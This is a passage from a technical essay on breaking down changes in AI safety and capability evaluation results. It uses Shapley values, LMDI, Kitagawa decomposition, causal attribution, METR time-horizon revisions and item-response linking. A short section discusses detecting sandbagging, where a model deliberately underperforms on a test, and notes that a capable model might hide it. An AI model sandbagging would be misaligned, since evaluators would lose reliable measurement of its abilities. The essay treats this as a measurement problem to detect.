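$$\phi_C = \Delta C\,\frac{B_0+B_1}{2} = 0.40 \times 0.35 = +0.14,$$

$$\phi_B = \Delta B\,\frac{C_0+C_1}{2} = -0.30 \times 0.40 = -0.12.$$

Each factor's share is the effect it has on its own plus half of the interaction. Audoly and colleagues get the same split in a worked example where two inputs are multiplied.

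The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of these properties. The contributions add up to the whole change. Two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same contribution. A factor that never makes a difference gets zero. The rule is also additive, so if total violations are the sum of cyber and biological violations, a factor's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to each.

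The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* considers the absence of an interaction term an advantage because it makes the results easier to interpret. That is a good reason to divide an interaction among the factors when it is small compared with the other terms. In the invented case, however, the interaction is six times the net change, and readers who see only +14 and −12 won't learn that the safeguards' effect tripled when the model improved.

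Sharing an interaction among factors is most misleading when a factor's effect changes sign. Gringras's question-splitting scaffold, for example, sharply lowered one model's measured safety and raised another's by slightly more. If a tester had moved from the first model to the second and added the scaffold at the same time, the scaffold's Shapley value would be +1.0, and a reader would conclude that the scaffold hardly mattered. The interaction is then the main finding and should be in the report.

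### The logarithmic mean Divisia method

Energy economists face a similar problem when they divide a change in energy use between economic growth and better efficiency. Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, traces this kind of analysis to studies of industrial electricity consumption in the early 1980s. The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) uses the fact that logarithms turn a product into a sum. Capability tripled and the share of attempts getting past the safeguards fell to 0.4 of its old value, so risk rose by a factor of $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. In logarithms, $\ln 3 + \ln 0.4 = \ln 1.2$, with no interaction left over. To convert back to points, the method multiplies each logarithm by the logarithmic mean of the two results,

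$$L = \frac{R_1-R_0}{\ln R_1-\ln R_0} = \frac{0.02}{0.182} \approx 0.110.$$

The contributions are

$$L\ln\frac{C_1}{C_0} \approx +0.1205, \qquad L\ln\frac{B_1}{B_0} \approx -0.1005,$$

which again sum to +0.02.

*Decomposition of Aggregate Energy and Gas Emission Intensities for Industry* (Ang and Choi, 1997) introduced the logarithmic mean because the older method, which used the ordinary average of the two results, left part of the change unexplained and handled zeros poorly. In the invented case, the ordinary average is 0.11 and the contributions would sum to 2.006 points instead of 2, so the choice of mean makes almost no difference here.

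*The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) cites a comparison of decomposition methods in which LMDI was preferred. Part of its appeal is that it leaves no residual. Muller (2006) rejects that as a reason for choosing a method, because every decomposition approximates an integral and approximations naturally leave residuals. Muller thinks a better test is how close a method comes to the exact integral when it is known, and LMDI seemed to do best on that test too.

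Writing the change in risk as an integral also shows what each method assumes. The integral treats $C$ and $B$ as moving continuously through the year and credits each small change in risk to the factor that caused it. If capability finishes moving before the safeguards start, the totals are +0.20 and −0.18. If both factors change by a constant amount per day, the totals are the Shapley values. If both change by a constant percentage per day, the totals are the LMDI figures. AI developers release new versions in jumps, so none of these paths matches what happened unless the capability and safeguard releases came one after the other.

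| Method | Capability | Mitigations | Interaction | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first | +0.20 | −0.18 | goes to mitigations | the model changed before the safeguards |
| Mitigations first | +0.08 | −0.06 | goes to capability | the safeguards changed before the model |
| Separate interaction | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.12 | last year's system is the starting point |
| Shapley value | +0.14 | −0.12 | split equally | every order counts the same |
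| LMDI | +0.12 | −0.10 | disappears in logarithms | proportional changes are what matter |

Zero is a serious problem for LMDI in safety work, where it is often the result a developer hopes for. Suppose the new safeguards stop every attempt, so that $B_1 = 0$ and risk falls from 0.10 to 0. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number. With 0.001, capability contributes +2.1 points and the safeguards −12.1; with one ten-billionth, they contribute +0.5 and −10.5. As the substitute shrinks further, capability's contribution approaches zero, even though the new model would still have tripled the risk under the old safeguards. The Shapley values need no substitute and are +10 for capability and −20 for the safeguards.

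A measured zero may also come from a test that was too small to catch a rare success, and then the analyst's choice of substitute for the zero affects the answer more than the data do. Another limitation of LMDI is that it needs a formula in which the factors multiply. The Shapley value needs only the results for the combinations, however the factors combine, so it is the better default for evaluation results.

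### Three factors or more

With $k$ factors there are $2^k$ combinations to run and $k!$ orders to average over. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations and more than 3.6 million orders. The number of orders costs little, because many orders share the same steps. Write $R(T)$ for the result when the factors in the set $T$ are new and the rest are old. The Shapley value of factor $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[R(T\cup\{j\})-R(T)\bigr],$$

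where $|T|$ is the number of factors in $T$. With three factors, the effect of changing $j$ before anything else has a weight of one third, and so does the effect of changing it last. The two cases in between get one sixth each.

Suppose the testers in the invented case also adopted a harness that lets either model complete 25% more tasks. Risk then rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The Shapley values are +15.5 percentage points for the model, −13.75 for the safeguards and +3.25 for the harness, which sum to 5.

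An analyst might reasonably treat the model and its harness as a single factor, whose success rate goes from 0.20 to 0.75. This factor gets +19.25 points and the safeguards get −14.25. The safeguards' contribution has grown by half a point because the analyst grouped the factors differently. LMDI doesn't have this weakness and gives the safeguards −11.3 points with either grouping.

The effect is small here, but an analyst who tries several lists and picks one after seeing the results can shift the attribution in a preferred direction. The plan should therefore fix the list in advance. Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value helps when some factors belong together. It divides the change among groups, then each group's share among its members. In the example, the safeguards get −14.25 points and the model and harness together get 19.25, of which 15.75 go to the model and 3.5 to the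 harness.

Audoly and colleagues recommend grouping factors to reduce the number of combinations testers must run. If grouping isn't enough, testers can draw a few orders at random and run only the combinations that these orders pass through. The contributions still add up to the whole change, because they do so within each order, but the random draw adds some error.

### Sampling error in the contributions

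Every contribution inherits the errors of the results that go into it. Suppose the testers estimate each of the four shares ($C_0$, $C_1$, $B_0$ and $B_1$) from its own 500 independent trials. To a good approximation, the variance of capability's Shapley value is

$$\left(\frac{B_0+B_1}{2}\right)^2\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(C_0)+\mathrm{Var}(C_1)\bigr]+\left(\frac{\Delta C}{2}\right)^2\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(B_0)+\mathrm{Var}(B_1)\bigr].$$

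This gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The same formula with the letters exchanged gives 1.2 for the safeguards.

| | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | +14.0 | +11.8 to +16.2 |
| Mitigations | −12.0 | −14.4 to −9.6 |
| Net change | +2.0 | −1.0 to +5.0 |

The net change could easily be zero even though both contributions are nonzero. A tester who looked only at the published results would find no significant change and might stop there, missing that the model's success rate had tripled.

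Because safeguards can fail, two systems with nearly equal results can have very different worst cases. Bypassing all the safeguards would have raised an attacker's success rate from 10% to 20% last year, and would raise it from 12% to 60% this year.

It is also safer to report contributions in points than in percentages when they have opposite signs. As percentages, capability accounts for 700% of the 2-point rise and the safeguards for minus 600%. Audoly and colleagues warn that reading contributions as proportions can mislead when some are negative.

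The errors in the table can't be combined as if they were independent, because both contributions depend on the same four estimates. The bootstrap accounts for this if the analyst recomputes both contributions from each draw.

Interactions are harder to estimate than contributions. Suppose the testers run the four combinations directly, with 500 separate prompts for each. Each Shapley value then has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 3.0 points. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1.5 points would take four times as many prompts. With a small budget, testers may be able to show that the model and the safeguards both mattered, but not how much they interacted.

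### A changed mix of tasks

The jump in $C$ from 0.20 to 0.60 could itself have two sources. The new model may be better at each kind of task, or the suite may contain more of the tasks that models find easy. Suppose that the suite did change after all:

| | Share of old suite | Share of new suite | Old model's success | New model's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
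| Hard tasks | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

These figures give the same averages as before: $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$ for the old year and $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$ for the new one.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this problem in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from one population being older. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formulas. With $s_k$ for the share of tasks of kind $k$ and $r_k$ for the success rate on them, the change in $C$ is

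$$\sum_k \frac{r_{k0}+r_{k1}}{2}\,(s_{k1}-s_{k0}) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{s_{k0}+s_{k1}}{2}\,(r_{k1}-r_{k0}).$$

The changed mix contributes $0.70 \times 0.40 - 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.20$. The change in success rates contributes $0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.20$, so half of the apparent gain in capability came from the easier suite.

Kitagawa's formula takes the average of the old and new weights, so it gives the same answer as the Shapley value with the mix and the success rates as the two factors. She also offered a version with a separate interaction term. In this example that term is zero because the new model is 20 points better on both kinds of task, so the division is the same whichever factor is changed first.

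In the full calculation, if the safeguards stop the same share of attempts on easy and hard tasks, the 2-point rise consists of +7 points from the easier suite, +7 from the better model and −12 from the safeguards. This year's system would have scored 8% on the old suite, compared with 10% for last year's system, and last year's system would have scored 20% on the new suite, compared with 12% for this year's. The published result went up even though this year's system did better than its predecessor on both suites.

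The method needs only each category's rate and share, so an outsider can apply it when the individual responses are secret. But it does not account for changes in the tasks within a category, so if this year's hard tasks are a little easier than last year's, it attributes the difference to the model. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each one.

Economists arrived at a related method through regression. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom knew of Kitagawa's work, each divided wage gaps into a part due to workers' different characteristics and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. People now often refer to a "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition", though Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that no single standard method has that name. They show that the two approaches give the same results when outcomes are yes or no, the explanatory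 variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A test of harmful tasks sorted by kind fits that description. The regression version is more useful when testers describe tasks by a number, such as how long a human expert needs.

Oaxaca interpreted the part of the wage gap due to different pay for the same characteristics as an estimate of discrimination. This is justified only if the regression includes every characteristic that employers legitimately reward. Similarly, evaluators who interpret the unexplained part of a change in results as "capability" could be wrong if their analysis omits task properties that affect results.

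A factor that predicts an outcome well in an ordinary regression may still account for little of the change in a decomposition. According to the U.S. Census Bureau manual, race could predict poverty well in each of two years while a change in racial composition explained almost none of the change in poverty rates. Likewise, difficulty may be the best predictor of whether a model completes a task and still contribute nothing to a year-on-year change if the mix of difficulty stayed the same.

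### Attributing a change to causal mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, turned the replacement of one part at a time into a general procedure. It starts from a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability of any combination of values:

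$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_j P(X_j \mid PA_j),$$

where $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$.

In the invented case, the task affects whether the model completes it, and the safeguards then determine whether the result gets through. The analyst estimates each mechanism from last year's data and again from this year's. The analyst then puts the new mechanisms into the old graph one at a time, computes the average outcome after each replacement, and averages each mechanism's effect over all orders of replacement. With $C$ and $B$ as the two mechanisms that changed, this again gives +0.14 and −0.12, but the procedure also handles longer chains of causes, where no simple product describes the result.

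The researchers also give a version that doesn't depend on the order. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to measure the total change in the distribution of all variables. Each mechanism's share of that total can be computed separately. This version can show where a system changed, but not whether the change made it safer. The divergence is never negative, so a better filter and a more dangerous model would both count as positive amounts of change.

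In simulations where they knew the right answer, Budhathoki and colleagues recovered the contributions accurately when they fitted the kind of equation that had produced the data. With a more flexible machine-learning model, the errors were larger and grew with the size of the change. A mechanism that didn't change still gets a small contribution, because two samples from it never give exactly the same estimate. The researchers suggest testing whether each mechanism changed and pooling both years' data where it didn't. Pooling is clearly right when the developer can show that the filter is the same file in both years, but a test that finds no significant change is weaker grounds for it.

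Their example with real data divides the difference in income between men and women in US census records from 1994. In the graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference came from differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. The analysis used only two of the 14 attributes in the records besides income, and the researchers chose the directions of the arrows from background knowledge. A different graph could have produced a different division, and they leave open how sensitive the method is to errors in the graph.

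Later work applies the idea to machine learning and tries to make the estimates more reliable. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) explains why a fixed model performs differently on new data. It treats each changed part of the data as a player and assigns zero to any part that stayed the same or changed without affecting performance. An evaluator could use this method to explain why one model scores differently on two suites. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) provides estimates that remain accurate when some of the fitted models are wrong, as long as others are right. These estimates can be used in a Shapley calculation. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the 2021 procedure as a way to find root causes by the order and size of their Shapley values.

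Ranking causes by size can mislead when they interact. In the invented case, the new model has a larger Shapley value than the new safeguards, 14 points against 12 in absolute terms. But putting last year's model into this year's system would lower risk by only 8 points, while bringing back last year's safeguards would raise it by 18, so the safeguards matter more to anyone deciding what to protect today.

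### Whether a fair share is a causal effect

One objection to the whole approach is that Shapley's four properties describe a fair way to share something out, and fairness has nothing to do with what causes what. In the invented system, the safeguards remove 6 points with the old model and 18 with the new one, so no experiment would show them removing the 12 points that the Shapley value gives them. A board that used the Shapley value to predict the effect of switching off the new safeguards would underestimate the rise by a third.

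The Shapley value also fits this problem awkwardly because it comes from a game in which players join a coalition to earn more together than apart. In the invented case, the two changes add 20 and −6 points separately, for a sum of 14, but only 2 points together. *Inequality Decomposition Values* addresses the same difficulty in dividing inequality among its sources, where the usual assumption that coalitions gain by merging does not hold in general. The paper shows that the Shapley value can still be derived from other principles, but this doesn't explain why a model and a filter should have equal claims on their interaction.

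The causal information comes from the runs, and averaging their results neither adds nor removes any. If the testers swapped the model and held everything else fixed, +20 and +8 are both causal effects, and the Shapley value of +14 is their average. This is the expected change in the result from replacing the model when a coin toss decides whether the safeguards have already been replaced.

The reply works less well when the analyst computed the results of the combinations from a causal graph instead of running them, because the contributions can then be read as causal only if the graph is correct. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* assumes that the researcher knows the true causal ordering of the variables, and Budhathoki and colleagues accept that if the data can't identify the graph, the data can't identify the Shapley values either. Evaluators are usually better placed than economists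 here. They know that an output filter acts after the model because somebody built it that way, and they can test its effect by replacing it, whereas economists can't reassign the occupations of everyone in a census.

The objection is right that few decisions depend on a coin toss, so a report shouldn't give only the Shapley value. A developer deciding whether to keep its new safeguards needs to know that they remove 18 points from the current model's result. If it is deciding whether to put the new model behind a partner company's older safeguards, it needs to know that the model adds 20 points there. Someone explaining to the public why the result barely changed can use +14 for the model and −12 for the safeguards, provided the four results are printed next to them.

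## Separating changes in the model from changes in the test

The same arithmetic works when one of the factors is the test. Bridging runs supply the figures. They use the same model on both versions of the test, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the test.

It is best to run both versions of the test within the same few weeks and to use several models, from weak to strong. A provider can change what it serves under an unchanged model name, and an evaluator comparing a new run with an archived one would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the test. Several models are needed because a new version may raise some models' results and lower others', as happened when METR revised its time horizon estimates in January 2026.

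### From Time Horizon 1 to 1.1

METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), had 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long a human needs, and 13 got both. The other 102 original tasks are identical in both versions. The tasks METR changed or removed were mostly confusing, easy to pass by cheating, or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

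METR also replaced its test software. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on all four combinations of suite and software, with these time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect | Effect of suite | Effect of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
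| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 | ×0.74 | ×0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 | ×0.98 | ×1.04 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 | ×1.37 | ×0.92 |

The last two columns are Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply to give the whole change. This scale suits time horizons because they grow by doubling, and a rise from 5 to 10 minutes then counts the same as one from 50 to 100. For o3, the effects are

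$$\text{suite}=\sqrt{\frac{116}{94}\times\frac{119}{78}}\approx 1.37,\qquad \text{software}=\sqrt{\frac{78}{94}\times\frac{119}{116}}\approx 0.92,$$

and $1.37\times 0.92\approx 1.27$, which is the rise from 94 to 119 minutes. There is also a sizeable interaction. The new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new suite and random noise, and relatively little to the software. The o3 figures are consistent with this, but the GPT-4o figures aren't, because GPT-4o's horizon nearly halved and the suite and the software contributed equally. However, METR published GPT-4o's new-suite horizons in whole minutes, and rounding alone means either change could have multiplied the horizon by anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.81.

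The confidence intervals are much wider than these effects. For o3 on the old suite in Vivaria, the interval runs from 49 to 171 minutes. But that interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which doesn't matter here because Vivaria and Inspect ran the same ones. METR's paired comparison is therefore more informative. On the old suite, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Moving to Inspect changed the five models' horizons by between −35% (GPT-4o) and +34% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), but the geometric average fell by only about 6%. METR's statement therefore describes the average fairly but is a poor guide to any single model.

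### How a new suite changed the growth rate

For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days under TH1 to 131 days under TH1.1. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year.

METR's estimates changed between TH1 and TH1.1 even though the models had not. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5, which came out 21 months later, went from 138 minutes to 214. This widened the gap between the two models from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time would have fallen from 159 days to 109.

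METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, but this seems to have caused very little of the change. For the seven models with both estimates in METR's comparison, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days under TH1 and 138 days under TH1.1, which is also a 21% reduction.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines start from the same old estimates for these three models.

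The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% interval (129 to 211 days). That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites overlap substantially, so a shift of this size is more surprising than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two doubling times estimate slightly different things, and both could be correct.

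A single conversion factor would not have made the old estimates comparable with the new ones, because the ratio of new to old varies too much between models. The geometric mean of that ratio across the seven models is 0.96, but multiplying the old estimates by 0.96 would give a horizon that is too long by a factor of 2.3 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and too short by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-5.

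METR could break down the suite's effect further without rerunning any models. Refitting the curves on the 102 unchanged tasks would show how much of the shift came from the other tasks. Restoring the old human times for the 13 tasks where nothing else changed would isolate the effect of the revised time estimates.

### Changes in the analysis

Changes in the analysis are the easiest to isolate, because testers can apply the old and the new method to the same stored results. METR had to do this in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in the way it fitted its curves. It models the probability that an AI succeeds on a task as

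$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the AI's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half. METR meant to choose the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed results most likely. Until 3 March, its code also subtracted a penalty of $\beta^2$, which made every curve a little too shallow.

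A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If the slope is too shallow, the curve reaches 50% too far out, making the horizon too long. For a weak model, the data mainly determine the lower part, so the same error makes the horizon too short. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

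An error of that size matters for a claim about one model but has little effect on the trend. Suppose a two-year series has a doubling time of 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024. If the last horizon falls by 20%, the first is unchanged and those in between shift in proportion, the doubling time rises to 93 days.

The fitted curve can also produce a shorter time horizon when a model's results improve. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow and removing them let it become steeper. A successor that differed from Opus 4.6 only in making no mistakes on short tasks would therefore seem less capable. METR saw a substantial fall of this kind only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest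 to the limit of what the suite can measure.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others don't fix the curve's shape in advance. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit uses the same slope for all models and puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. An analyst who adopted this method only for new models would record a false slowdown.

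In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questioned an assumption behind all these curves, that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. It fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a model series improved at a constant rate, its horizon would rise quickly through that range and progress would then seem to slow down, even if the test stayed the same.

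### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, so the times for the rest are guesses.

The longest recorded task times are more likely than others to be too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate how much, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for frontier models.

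The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) made the opposite correction in late November, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who failed would presumably have needed longer, and taking their attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An analyst who corrects for only one of these problems will raise or lower the estimates depending on which one they studied.

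The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the growth rate stays the same. An error that gets worse with longer tasks would change the growth rate. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, though the data did not allow a test of this. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than the published trend. AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

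These effects on the trend are small compared with the 21% change that came with TH1.1, which supports METR's view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its results. If there is only one day to explain a change in the trend, it is best spent examining the task list.

### The update of November 2026

By then, the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and called the benchmark nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which takes a human more than 30 hours.

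METR published its replacement on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

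The longer tasks can change the measured horizons of strong models much more than those of weak ones. A weak model will fail them, as expected from its old curve, so its horizon will hardly change. The horizon of a model near the top of the old suite was an extrapolation, and data from the longer tasks could move it a long way in either direction. Comparing a new model's horizon on the new tasks with Opus 4.6's on the old ones would mix that correction with real progress. Bridging runs are therefore most useful for the strongest older models.

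In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none of them useful. Changes from a score of zero are hard to track because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Models could improve a great deal at designing evaluations before this result changed. The researchers' standards could also change, so they should rescore some of this year's designs next year, mixed in with the new ones, without being told which are which.

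The choice of the earlier trend also matters. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and estimates near four months come from recent models. Newsroom America, however, gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months. Someone who used that figure as the original rate and found four months again would report steady growth and miss the earlier acceleration.

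### Linking two suites through shared tasks

When the old models are no longer available, tasks that appear in both versions can connect them. The usual tool is *item response theory*, which designers of school and university examinations developed to compare people who took different versions of a test. An *item* is a single question or task. In a common form of the theory, the probability that system $i$ succeeds on item $j$ is

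$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ describes how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. METR's curve has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR takes difficulty from people's times, whereas item response theory estimates it from the systems' own successes and failures. METR's curve also gives the slope to the AI instead of the task.

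The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two suites that analysts fit separately will have different zeros. (Their units can differ as well, unless the analyst fixes $a_j$ at 1, as in the example below.) Shared items, or *anchor items*, remove the difference, provided they are as hard as they were before. Suppose a suite of cyber tasks keeps five old tasks:

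| Shared task | Difficulty in old fit | Difficulty in new fit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

Results on four of the five tasks consistently put the new scale about 0.3 below the old one. The fifth task has *drifted*, perhaps because somebody published a solution and newer models learned it.

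Last year's model had an ability of 0.50 on the old scale, and this year's has 0.90 on the new one. Without the drifted task, the average shift is −0.325, which puts this year's model at 1.225 on the old scale, an improvement of 0.73. Including the drifted task, whose solution leaked, changes the average shift to −0.52 and raises the measured improvement by about a quarter, to 0.92.

The shift is itself an estimate, because a different choice of anchors would have given a slightly different one. Its standard error is the *link error*. With $d_j$ for the shift of item $j$, $\bar d$ for the average and $L$ for the number of anchors, it is

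$$LE=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j(d_j-\bar d)^2}{L(L-1)}}.$$

This gives 0.05 for the four stable tasks and 0.20 for all five. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, has the same problem, because each round keeps some questions and replaces others. When it compares two rounds, it adds the link error to the sampling errors:

$$SE_{\text{change}}=\sqrt{SE_0^2+SE_1^2+LE^2}.$$

If each ability in the example has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of the improvement is 0.15 with four anchors and 0.24 with all five. More runs of each model would reduce the errors in the two abilities but not the link error, which needs more anchors. The link error affects every model on the new suite in the same way, so it doesn't matter when testers compare two of this year's models, but it does when they compare this year with last. If the suite is renewed every year, each renewal adds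 another link error. After four renewals with independent link errors of 0.05 each, the total link error is 0.10.

A small link error is reassuring only if the anchors fail independently. If all the old tasks leaked together, they would all become easier by about the same amount, so the link error would be tiny. The analyst would then mistake the effect of the leaked answers for greater ability in the new model. This is another reason to keep part of the suite private.

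Comparing public with private tasks is a useful check, but the result can be hard to interpret. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public. When METR left them out, most recent models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%, while Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The gap probably reflects a real strength rather than a leak. Nearly all of it came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. If so, discarding the tasks as drifted would have removed real progress. An analyst should drop an anchor only for a reason unrelated to its effect on the result, and should publish the estimate with and without it.

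### What item response theory found in safety benchmarks

Safety evaluations add another difficulty, because a model can become safer in one respect and less safe in another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest study of this kind so far. It fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between the language models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

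A link on a single scale cannot correct for a change in how much a suite tests each factor. Suppose a new suite has more prompts about truthfulness and fewer that test refusals. A model that refuses a lot but often makes things up will score worse on it, and one that refuses less but rarely makes things up will score better. Shifting the scale would move both scores in the same direction, so it cannot correct both. Testers would need anchors and a separate result for each factor.

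The study also found that well-chosen items estimate a model's score on the full benchmark more accurately than a random subset of the same size. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough when each was chosen based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. At that cost, bridging runs could include every model still available. But ten items can't show which kinds of harm changed. A developer who learned which items testers favour could also train for them.

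Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same method to detect when a provider had changed the model behind an interface and to detect naive forms of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Both checks are useful before a bridging run, which is worthless if the model has changed or is sandbagging. The method may miss sandbagging by a capable model, which might fail in a way that looks more natural.

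### Changes in the harness

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* is the largest controlled comparison of harnesses on safety benchmarks mentioned so far. It tested six models in four configurations, one without a scaffold and three with different scaffolds, and collected 62,808 observations. Because every model ran in every configuration, the experiment can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's and show how the two interact. A yearly series usually has only one configuration per model.

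If the observations are spread evenly, each of the 24 combinations has about 2,600. With roughly 80% of responses counting as safe, that is enough to detect an average scaffold effect of about one percentage point. So the finding that two of the scaffolds changed the average by less than a point is not just the result of too little data.

The averages don't justify correcting one model's results with a change measured on another. A tester who used only Claude Opus 4.6 to bridge to the question-splitting scaffold would add 16.8 points to every sycophancy result from the new harness. Llama 4's result, which that scaffold had raised by 18.8 points, would then be 35.6 points too high. Every model in a comparison needs its own bridging run unless testers have evidence that the harness affects them all alike.

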